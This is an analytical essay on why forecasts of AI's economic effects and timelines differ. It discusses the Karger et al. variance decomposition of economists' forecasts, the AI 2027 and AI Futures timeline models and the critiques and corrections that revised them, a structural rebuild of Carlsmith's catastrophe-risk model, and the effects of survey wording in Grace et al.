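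Economists who make the same assumption about AI can still differ widely in their forecasts. About 23 percent of them forecast growth of at least 5 percent for 2025 to 2029 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 in that scenario is 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the other economists. The rate was 62.6 percent in early 2025.

### From three numbers to a distribution

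Karger and colleagues needed a full probability distribution from each respondent to divide the variance, but they had only three points on each curve, so they fitted a standard shape through the points. They used the normal distribution (the bell curve) for growth. They used the beta distribution, which has limits at both ends, for percentages that must lie between 0 and 100, and the gamma distribution, which has only a lower limit, for household income.

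Suppose an economist gave the median answer to every growth question. Their unconditional central forecast would be 2.5 percent, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.0 to 4.0 percent. In a normal distribution, that range is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 3.0 / 2.56, or about 1.2 points. In the rapid scenario, the central forecast would be 3.3 percent and the range 1.2 to 5.5 percent, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

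The respondents had given no ranges for slow or moderate progress. Karger and colleagues merged these two scenarios into one and worked out what each person must believe about it for their other answers to be consistent. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the averages must satisfy:

unconditional average = p × rapid average + (1 − p) × slow/moderate average

With p at 14 percent, the economist in the example must expect growth of (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 = 2.4 percent in the merged scenario. A similar equation gives its variance:

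unconditional variance = p × rapid variance + (1 − p) × slow/moderate variance + p(1 − p) × gap²

The gap between the two scenario averages is 0.9 points. Solving the equation gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the merged scenario.

The calculation has no solution for some people's answers. If the same economist gave rapid progress a 50 percent chance, the rapid scenario alone would contribute more variance than the whole unconditional forecast contains, leaving a negative variance for the slow/moderate scenario. Karger and colleagues removed such distributions. They put the proportion at 11 to 21 percent for economists, depending on the question and year, although the table in their appendix lists 6 to 16 percent. Among the general public it reached 42 percent. They note that the cause may be the respondent's beliefs or the shape of the fitted curve.

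This filter tends to remove people who think rapid progress is likely. The published variances imply that the economists left in the calculation for 2030 growth gave rapid progress an average probability of about 13 percent, compared with 14 percent in the full sample. The change is larger for AI experts, because the filter removed 22 percent of their distributions for that question. Those who remained gave rapid progress about 10 percent on average, while the median in the full group was 15 percent.

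### Dividing the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues then pooled the distributions, which amounts to drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's distribution for that scenario. Forecasters who think rapid progress is likely get more weight in the rapid scenario.

They apply the law of total variance twice, first to the scenarios and then to the forecasters, to separate the uncertainty within each forecaster's predictions from the disagreement between forecasters. Their appendix illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it does not. For both forecasters, the standard deviation of growth is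 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 in the other.

The average probability of rapid progress is 25 percent. A counts four times as much as B in the rapid scenario, so the pooled average there is 7.6 percent. In the other scenario it is 2.24 percent, which leaves a gap of 5.36 points. The four parts of the variance are then:

- **Uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario.** The forecasters' own variances are 0.81 under rapid progress and 0.36 otherwise. Weighted by the scenario probabilities, they average 0.47.
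- **Disagreement about effects.** A and B expect different growth in the same scenario, 8 against 6 percent and 2 against 2.4. This adds 0.19.
- **Uncertainty about which scenario will happen.** Neither forecaster is sure. The average of p(1 − p) for the two is 0.165, and multiplying it by the squared gap gives 4.74.
- **Disagreement about progress.** The probabilities of 40 and 10 percent each lie 15 points from their average, a variance of 0.0225. Multiplied by the squared gap, this gives 0.65.

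Disagreement about progress makes up 11 percent of the total of 6.05, and disagreement about effects makes up 3 percent, so the method can produce Cunningham's result when the answers support it. The table shows that the economists' answers produced the opposite result.

| Share of total variance | Invented pair | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
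| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of growth to 2030, 94.9 percent of the variance lies within scenarios and 5.1 percent between them. Disagreement about AI's economic effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. For labour force participation in 2050, it is about two hundred times as large. Economists who agree on the pace of AI progress still differ widely on how many people will be working or looking for work that year.

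The pattern also holds among groups other than economists. In every group, for every outcome and both years, disagreement about progress accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. Among AI experts, disagreement about effects accounts for 62 percent of the variance for participation in 2050.

About 84 percent of the variance in the pooled growth forecast comes from uncertainty that individual economists express, rather than from either kind of disagreement between them. The forecast would therefore remain wide even if they all agreed, and narrowing it substantially would require reducing each economist's own uncertainty.

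"Disagreement about effects" is also a broad category, covering every reason two economists might expect different growth in the same scenario. Some of those reasons, such as immigration or trade policy, have little to do with AI. Of the 16.1 percent for growth, 10.5 points come from the slow/moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. For participation in 2050, the slow/moderate scenario contributes 32.2 of the 39.7 points. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement about the future of the US economy, and the survey cannot show how much. But even the 5.6 points from the rapid scenario are nearly twenty times the share for disagreement about progress.

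### Why disagreement about progress counts for so little

Economists do disagree about AI progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario anything from 17 to 60 percent, and the rapid scenario from 7 to 20 percent. These differences hardly affect the variance of growth because economists do not expect the scenario to make much difference to growth. With two scenarios, the variance between them is:

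between-scenario variance = p(1 − p) × gap²

The standard deviation of the pooled growth forecast is 1.494 points, so the total variance is 2.23. Differences between scenarios account for 5.1 percent of that variance, or 0.114. Dividing 0.114 by p(1 − p), which is 0.113 when p is 13 percent, gives a squared gap of about 1. Economists as a group therefore expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to annual growth by 2030.

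A gap of one point is small next to the uncertainty within each scenario, where the standard deviation is 1.98 points under rapid progress and 1.36 otherwise. The small gap also limits how much disagreement about progress could contribute. If half the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, the variance of their probabilities would be 0.25, the largest possible. Multiplying that by the squared gap of 1 gives a contribution of 0.25, which is still less than the 0.36 that disagreement about effects contributes now.

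The economists' probabilities may already be out of date. By late 2026, AI had reached the slow scenario's milestone for software, since models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In research, it had passed the slow scenario, in which AI only rarely produces new solutions to hard problems. The slow scenario also has robots doing specific, repetitive work in advanced factories, and carmakers have been testing humanoid robots in their plants. The moderate scenario requires more, including robots that can work in any US home and cars that can drive anywhere a person can.

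Economists who answered now might well think rapid progress more likely, and economists on another panel already gave it a median of 20 percent in February 2026. But a higher probability alone would not change the result much. If p rose to 50 percent and everything else stayed the same, the between-scenario variance would be 0.25 × 1, or 0.25. The variance within scenarios would also rise, because growth is more uncertain under rapid progress:

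0.5 × 1.98² + 0.5 × 1.36² = 2.88

The between-scenario share would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.88), or about 8 percent, up from 5 percent. It would rise much further only if economists changed their minds about how much rapid progress adds to growth.

### Problems with the scenarios and the survey

Each scenario combines several abilities, so two people answering the same question can assume different things. One might take "rapid progress" to mean very capable software but clumsy robots, while another assumes that both are very capable. If they then forecast different growth, the calculation treats the whole difference as disagreement about economics, when part of it is about AI. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham, but think the effect is small. In their written explanations, most respondents who departed from the scenario did so in the same direction,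 assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

Evidence from a sister survey with nearly identical scenarios suggests that readings can differ more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the EA Forum, argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence, and that the survey should have offered an option with little or no progress. One of the survey's authors replied that respondents could choose the slow scenario as the best match for anything slower, and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today are unlikely to picture the same AI when they read a description of 2030.

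The scenarios are also coarse. The rapid one has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that barely meets the description and AI that leaves no work for people. In Korinek and Suh's model, long-run growth differs ninefold depending on whether any human tasks remain. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found that people's written explanations assumed a consistent mix of abilities, but this is weaker evidence of agreement about how far beyond the threshold AI would go. In the worst case for the survey's conclusion, where all the disagreement in the rapid scenario is really about AI progress, disagreement about progress would account for 5.9 percent of the variance in growth and disagreement about effects for 10.5 percent.

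Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides a little disagreement about progress. With the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts, keeping all three scenarios separate raises the between-scenario variance from 0.11 to 0.19, which is between 8 and 9 percent of the total. One economist might give the slow scenario a 60 percent probability and another might give it 17 percent. If the 43-point difference goes entirely to the moderate scenario, where growth is 0.6 points higher, their growth forecasts differ by only about a quarter of a point.

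Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may have narrowed the answers. The survey displayed past growth prominently next to the growth questions, which Karger and colleagues give as one possible reason their respondents forecast less growth than some people in the AI industry do. Before giving their scenario probabilities, respondents also saw an earlier expert panel's averages of 30 percent for slow progress, 48 for moderate and 22 for rapid. Anchoring on past growth would shrink the gap between scenarios, and anchoring on the earlier panel would make respondents' probabilities more alike, so both would make disagreement about progress look smaller than it is.

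### Forecasters who expect a much larger gap

Some people expect rapid progress to add far more than one percentage point to growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published scenarios. In one, from an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. Another, Korinek and Suh's 20-year path to full automation, implies a gap of about 16 points.

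A person might expect a gap of 15 points but otherwise share the economists' probabilities and uncertainty. The squared gap would then be 225 instead of 1, so the between-scenario variance would be 0.113 × 225, or 25.4. The variance within scenarios would still be about 2.1. More than 90 percent of this person's uncertainty about growth would therefore be about which scenario will happen.

The same arithmetic applies to disagreement. The economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a variance of about 0.0067, or a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In a group where everyone expects a gap of 15 points, the same spread of probabilities would contribute 1.5 to the variance, four times as much as the economists' disagreement about effects. The two contributions would be equal at a gap of about seven points. The true threshold is probably higher, since people who expect large effects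 are likely to disagree more about their size.

Cunningham may therefore be right about one group of people, and Karger and colleagues about another. For people who expect AI to transform the economy if it arrives, the main question is whether it will. The timing of AI matters little to the growth forecasts of people who expect a modest boost in any case.

Cunningham's claim, though, is mainly about the distance between economists and AI insiders, and which disagreement matters more there depends on how confident the insiders are of rapid progress. In a hypothetical group that is half economists and half insiders, everyone expects growth of 2.3 percent without rapid progress. The economists give rapid progress a 13 percent chance and expect 3.3 percent growth if it happens, while the insiders expect 18 percent. If the insiders give rapid progress a 50 percent chance, disagreement about effects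 contributes 11.1 to the variance and disagreement about progress contributes 5.5. If they give it an 80 percent chance, the figures are 12.1 and 20.9, so disagreement about progress matters more even though both groups' growth forecasts for each scenario are unchanged.

The AI experts in the survey do not resemble these insiders. Judging by the published variances, they expected a gap of only about 1.2 points for growth to 2030. But for the late 2040s, a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10 percent growth or more in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent in the pooled distributions so that extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance, which means growth of 18 or 30 percent would have counted as 10. With about 2 percent growth in the slow/moderate scenario, the cap limits the gap to roughly eight points, barely above the seven at which disagreement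 about progress would start to matter as much as disagreement about effects.

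## The view that the structure of the model matters most

The dates in scenarios of AI progress usually come from a timeline forecast, an estimate of when AI will reach a stated ability. Korinek and Suh took their dates from Geoffrey Hinton. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 about how AI could become superintelligent, took its timing from its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing.

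Moving such a date can change a growth forecast a lot. Suppose, as a crude version of Korinek and Suh's model, that growth jumps from 2 to 18 percent once AI can do every task. Growth over a decade then averages 13.2 percent if the jump comes after three years, but 5.2 percent if it comes after eight. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect rapid progress to add only about one point to growth, so in their forecast the same five-year delay would lower the average by only half a point.

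Many timeline forecasts come from their own models, so two people can agree about the data but arrive at different scenarios because they use different equations. A variance calculation would count that difference as disagreement about AI progress. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, reports that improvements to the modelling changed the team's views more than new data did. Kokotajlo writes that, for the period after AI takes over coding, disputes about the right model currently matter more than evidence about its inputs.

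### How the AI 2027 model worked

The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. It relied on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI abilities. METR times people doing software tasks and then checks which of those tasks AI can complete. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

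The simpler of the model's two versions started from a horizon of 15 minutes, which doubled every 4.5 months at first. The forecasters chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years, and a co-author chose 1.5 months. The model calculated how long the horizon would take to reach that length, added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research. A Monte Carlo simulation repeated this with different inputs.

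The forecasters were unsure what curve the horizon would follow. They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes the same time, and a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. On the second curve, n doublings take:

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Reaching a horizon of 1.5 months of work from 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, and reaching 10 years takes about 16.3. Before any allowance for AI's help with research, the waiting times are as follows:

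| Horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

In an analysis of variance that weights the four results equally, the curve accounts for 61 percent of the variance, the required horizon for 29 percent and their interaction for 10 percent. The choice of curve therefore matters more than an 80-fold difference in one input, the required horizon. But the initial doubling time is also an input, and the forecasters' 80 percent range for it ran from 2.5 to 9 months. Across that range, the longest wait in the table would vary from 41 to 147 months, a larger difference than the curve makes.

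### The criticism of the curve

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal went through the model's code in 2025 and objected to its structure more than to its numbers.

The superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon after a fixed time, equal to the first doubling time divided by the rate at which doublings shorten. With the model's central values, that is 4.5 months / 0.1, or 45 months. The starting horizon is not in the formula, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The team's original simulations held the rate at which doublings shorten constant at 10 percent,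 even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential curve with new inputs, and the other was a different faster-than-exponential formula. Both had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted the past almost equally well. By 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The data available in 2025 could not show which was right.

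Another exercise compared six curves, each defensible with plausible arguments about which data to trust. The table shows when each curve would reach the horizons the two forecasters chose.

| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
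| Exponential growth at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The alternative three-number formula | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. They also do not separate structure from inputs. The two exponential curves have the same equation and differ only in the doubling time, which moves the later date by about six years. The last curve depends on a ceiling that titotal set arbitrarily.

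Another objection concerned how the model represented AI's help with research. It used a multiplier for how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Running the equation backwards from a multiplier of 1.1 in 2025 gave about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI had slowed research down. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent between 2022 and 2024.

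The second version of the model had more steps, and titotal considered it worse in many ways. Its documentation described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, to estimate when AI would match the best human score, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The team had assumed that the curve's upper limit was a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the limit from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. If the limit were below the best human score, the curve would imply that AI never reaches that score.

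### The reply and the corrected date

The team defended the curve but accepted several of the corrections. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces the odd values for the past to a programming error. Lifland had estimated a research multiplier of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The published code calculated the halfway value from the multipliers themselves:

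√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to do the calculation on the part of each multiplier above 1, because that part is the contribution from AI:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Changing the path between those values delayed the median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months, with no change in the data or in either estimate.

This was a third of the total correction. The team addressed the mistakes and weaknesses that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few smaller fixes of its own. Together, these changes moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

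The team conceded that its original reasoning for the superexponential curve was underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given the curve more than 45 percent weight. Its main argument considers an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so this AI's time horizon would have no upper limit. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon's growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

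The team also argues that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills could go from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks more easily than from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones, which depend more on specialised knowledge.

The first argument depends on measuring tasks by human time. Some who reject it think of a task's length as its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it takes. By that definition, some tasks would be too hard even for a very capable AI. So part of the dispute about the equation is over what its variable measures. The argument also does not establish when growth speeds up. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and his estimates implied a gentler curve than the model's at short horizons and a much steeper one at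 long horizons.

titotal's complaint about the starting horizon has a partial answer. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who assumes a much shorter present horizon should also assume a longer present doubling time, because on a superexponential curve doublings are slower when AI is less capable. This makes the curve more coherent, but the forecaster still has to choose the two inputs together, and few measurements exist to guide the choice.

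### A five-year shift in the forecast

In December 2025, the team replaced both versions with the AI Futures Model. It extrapolates the time horizon against "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Growth in effective compute depends on chips, staff, experiments and AI's help with research. The model then estimates how AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and how quickly superintelligence follows.

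With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference of about five years into four parts:

| Change | Kind of change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for growth of the time horizon | Inputs | About 1 year |
| Less effect from AI's help with research | Equations | About 2 years |
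| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | Inputs | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as necessary for research | Equations | About 1 year |

Changes to the equations account for about three years of the five-year delay. The team attributes only 0.6 years to new observations, which showed the 80 percent time horizon growing more slowly than the old inputs predicted. The other 4.4 years or so come from new judgements or new equations.

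One cause of the two-year item was a hidden assumption in the old model that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The team had not noticed that this ignored diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to need more research than the last. The other cause was that the AI systems that come before a superhuman coder help less in the new model. The programming error that titotal found explains half of that reduction, and the rest comes from a less optimistic way of filling in the values between today's AI and a superhuman coder.

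These figures are rounded and are not variance shares. They describe one path from the old model to the new one, and making the changes in another order could divide the five years differently. Some of the equation changes corrected mistakes rather than choosing between two defensible equations. But the original range of uncertainty didn't include those mistakes, so the simulation's spread was too narrow, and resampling could not have revealed why.

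The choice of equations also affects how fast AI improves after it has automated AI research. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 30 percent less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. Doublings still get faster in 38 percent of simulations. The team attributes the slower result mainly to its new framework for estimating this stage, and most of the numerical difference comes from how quickly AI gains research taste. The framework therefore made the result depend heavily on an input that the old model had not estimated separately.

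### Testing one structural choice

Kokotajlo tested how his forecast for the "automated coder" changes if the time horizon grows exponentially instead of superexponentially. This milestone, slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. With his other inputs unchanged, exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggested, the date moved up to 2030.

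| | Doubling time of about 5.5 months | Doubling time of about 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 | Not reported |
| Exponential | 2034 | 2030 |

Changing the curve moves the date by five years in the first column, and changing the doubling time moves it by four years in the second row. Nobody can calculate the interaction between the two without the missing date. Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast used a four-month doubling time and put the automated coder in mid-2028, although it also lowered the horizon that the milestone requires. This suggests that with faster doubling, changing the curve moves the date by only a year or two, because AI reaches the milestone before the two curves diverge much.

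Whether the curve counts as structure at all depends on how the modeller writes the equation. The AI Futures Model covers every case with one number, d, the effective compute needed for each doubling divided by the amount needed for the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, faster if d is below 1 and slower if it is above 1. The total for n doublings is:

effective compute needed = first doubling × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹)

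Effective compute is measured here on a logarithmic scale, so each unit represents multiplication by a fixed factor. On this scale, sixteen doublings together need 16 times the increase in effective compute that the first one needs if d is 1, 9.2 times if d is 0.92 (the team's median estimate), and 23.7 times if d is 1.05. The earlier model used a switch to select the curve, but this one represents the same uncertainty as an input, so a sensitivity analysis would count it as input uncertainty.

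The forecast date of the automated coder is very sensitive to d. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing d alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The present doubling time and the horizon required for the milestone also have large effects. The project's own sensitivity analysis found that some inputs matter far more than others, and the project's website has a slider for each of the five most influential.

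Simplifying the equations can reduce this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight and does not use the time horizon. METR's model predicts that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. Lifland's forecasts from the AI Futures Model are for a different milestone, but the dates are close. Very different equations can therefore lead to similar dates, at least when their builders share a view of recent progress.

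### Allowing for errors nobody has found

No sensitivity analysis can test a factor that the model leaves out. Lifland adjusts the model's output by hand to account for such factors. In December 2025, his inputs gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown mistakes and limitations in the model, and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which he thought the milestone 90 percent likely, from 2062 to 2085.

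He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. After the later corrections, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. The new adjustment was smaller than it would otherwise have been because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 6 percent chance that AI able to do almost everything would still not exist in 2050. Neither adjustment comes from a calculation, but they are the only parts of these forecasts that include doubt about the equations as a whole. The 23 years Lifland added to the upper end make up a large part of his total range.

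### What moved the dates in 2026

The next revision came almost entirely from data and inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches the best human experts at almost every cognitive task also moved about 1.5 years earlier.

METR had published a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate,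 so a good part of his revision came from his judgement about the milestone rather than from measured progress.

This is evidence against the view that structure always matters most. In three months, with the main equations unchanged, new data and inputs moved the medians about 1.5 years earlier. The equation changes of December 2025 had delayed the superhuman coder date by about three years, twice as much. Inputs also mattered in an older model, the researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired parts of the AI Futures Model. It originally gave a median of about 2040 for AI with transformative effects, and correcting its inputs moves the median to around 2030.

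Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the same equations as each other, but their medians in the first-quarter update were two years apart. Differences in their inputs and final adjustments must explain all of that gap.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the structure again, but the forecast dates hardly changed. The team had become dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, and disagreement about d could lead to very different forecasts. It began to also locate the milestone using the leading AI developer's revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

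The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The waiting time is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

Counting from mid-2026, this gives spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average. Starting from 1.04 would make the wait 44 months, and starting from 4 would make it 13.

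The team fitted a curve linking the leading developer's revenue to a general index of AI capability. Until then, revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The team expected revenue growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as its median. It then had to guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. A cruder calculation in the December 2025 post extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That date is for AI that makes up most of the world economy, a much later stage than automated coding.

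All three bases gave similar dates for the automated coder. The team combined them into one forecast, giving uplift the most weight, and its timelines became slightly shorter. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He also compared real events with the story in *AI 2027* and found that they were moving at about 75 percent of the story's pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60 percent of the pace, the date would be early 2028.

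The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be. The same people chose the inputs for all three bases, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. The three bases also share the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its projections of computing power and its treatment of AI's help with research, so a mistake in those parts would move all three dates together.

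The same update corrected a calculation that would have made progress look too fast as AI's help with research increased. It also clarified whether the forecasts allow for slowdowns such as government intervention. The documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that progress would go as fast as technology allows. The forecasts now explicitly assume no such slowdowns.

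### A structural test on catastrophe risk

Changing a model's structure can also change its estimate of danger, even if the forecaster keeps the same probabilities. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps leading to catastrophe. Froolow, a professional modeller with experience in health economics, argued that AI risk analysts had put much effort into refining such probabilities and very little into checking whether the steps were the right ones.

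Froolow's rebuilt version accounts for when each step happens, which made no difference in the original structure. In the new version, the outcome depends on whether a catastrophe from out-of-control AI comes before other events, such as a solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably do what people intend). If researchers solve alignment first, the catastrophe cannot happen.

The numbers came from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. To isolate the effect of structure, the rebuilt model kept the probability of each step at the survey average and drew only the dates at random from the answers. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model using only median dates would always have the solution arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. Including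 the full range of dates cut the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

The main objection is that the rebuilt model treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero at once. Froolow acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic. If researchers make gradual progress, or have to solve the problem again for each more capable generation of AI, extra time might help less than it does in the model. Respondents may also have already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the probabilities of the original steps, in which case the new structure counts that possibility twice.

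Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule, so the total risk fell by less than the risk from out-of-control AI did. Other changes to the structure could raise the estimate. Carlsmith's structure requires several things to go wrong before there is a catastrophe, but the AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe may be the default and that several things have to go right to prevent it.

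A reduction of a third is also small compared with the differences between forecasters. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, cutting the concerned group's final median by a third would still leave it more than 100 times the sceptics' median.

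## The view that survey design and pooling account for much of the spread

Froolow's model took its probabilities and dates from a survey, as many AI forecasts do. Survey answers can change greatly with the wording of the question, and the published number also depends on who answered and how the researchers combined the answers. Two forecasts can therefore differ even when the people behind them hold the same beliefs about AI and the economy. If method matters most, using the same questions and pooling rule would remove much of the spread.

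### Two questions about nearly the same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts, which ran the survey, randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its questions, so differences in the answers between versions should come from the wording and not from the people.

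One version asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked 774 people when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both versions told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what firms would adopt. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys that asked both questions, respondents put the date for occupations decades later.

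| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 69-year gap between the task and occupation versions. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then about a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Part of the gap may therefore reflect real beliefs about robots or about disruptions to science.

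The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years. For machines that can do every task, the forecast probability reached 50 percent at 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second.

The raw answers show the same inconsistency between question formats. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents asked for the year when the probability reaches 50 percent gave a median answer of 20 years away. Those asked for the probability 20 years ahead gave a median answer of 30 percent. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the published dates give the two equal weight.

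The answers to a different question provide a partial check. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for every task than to the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

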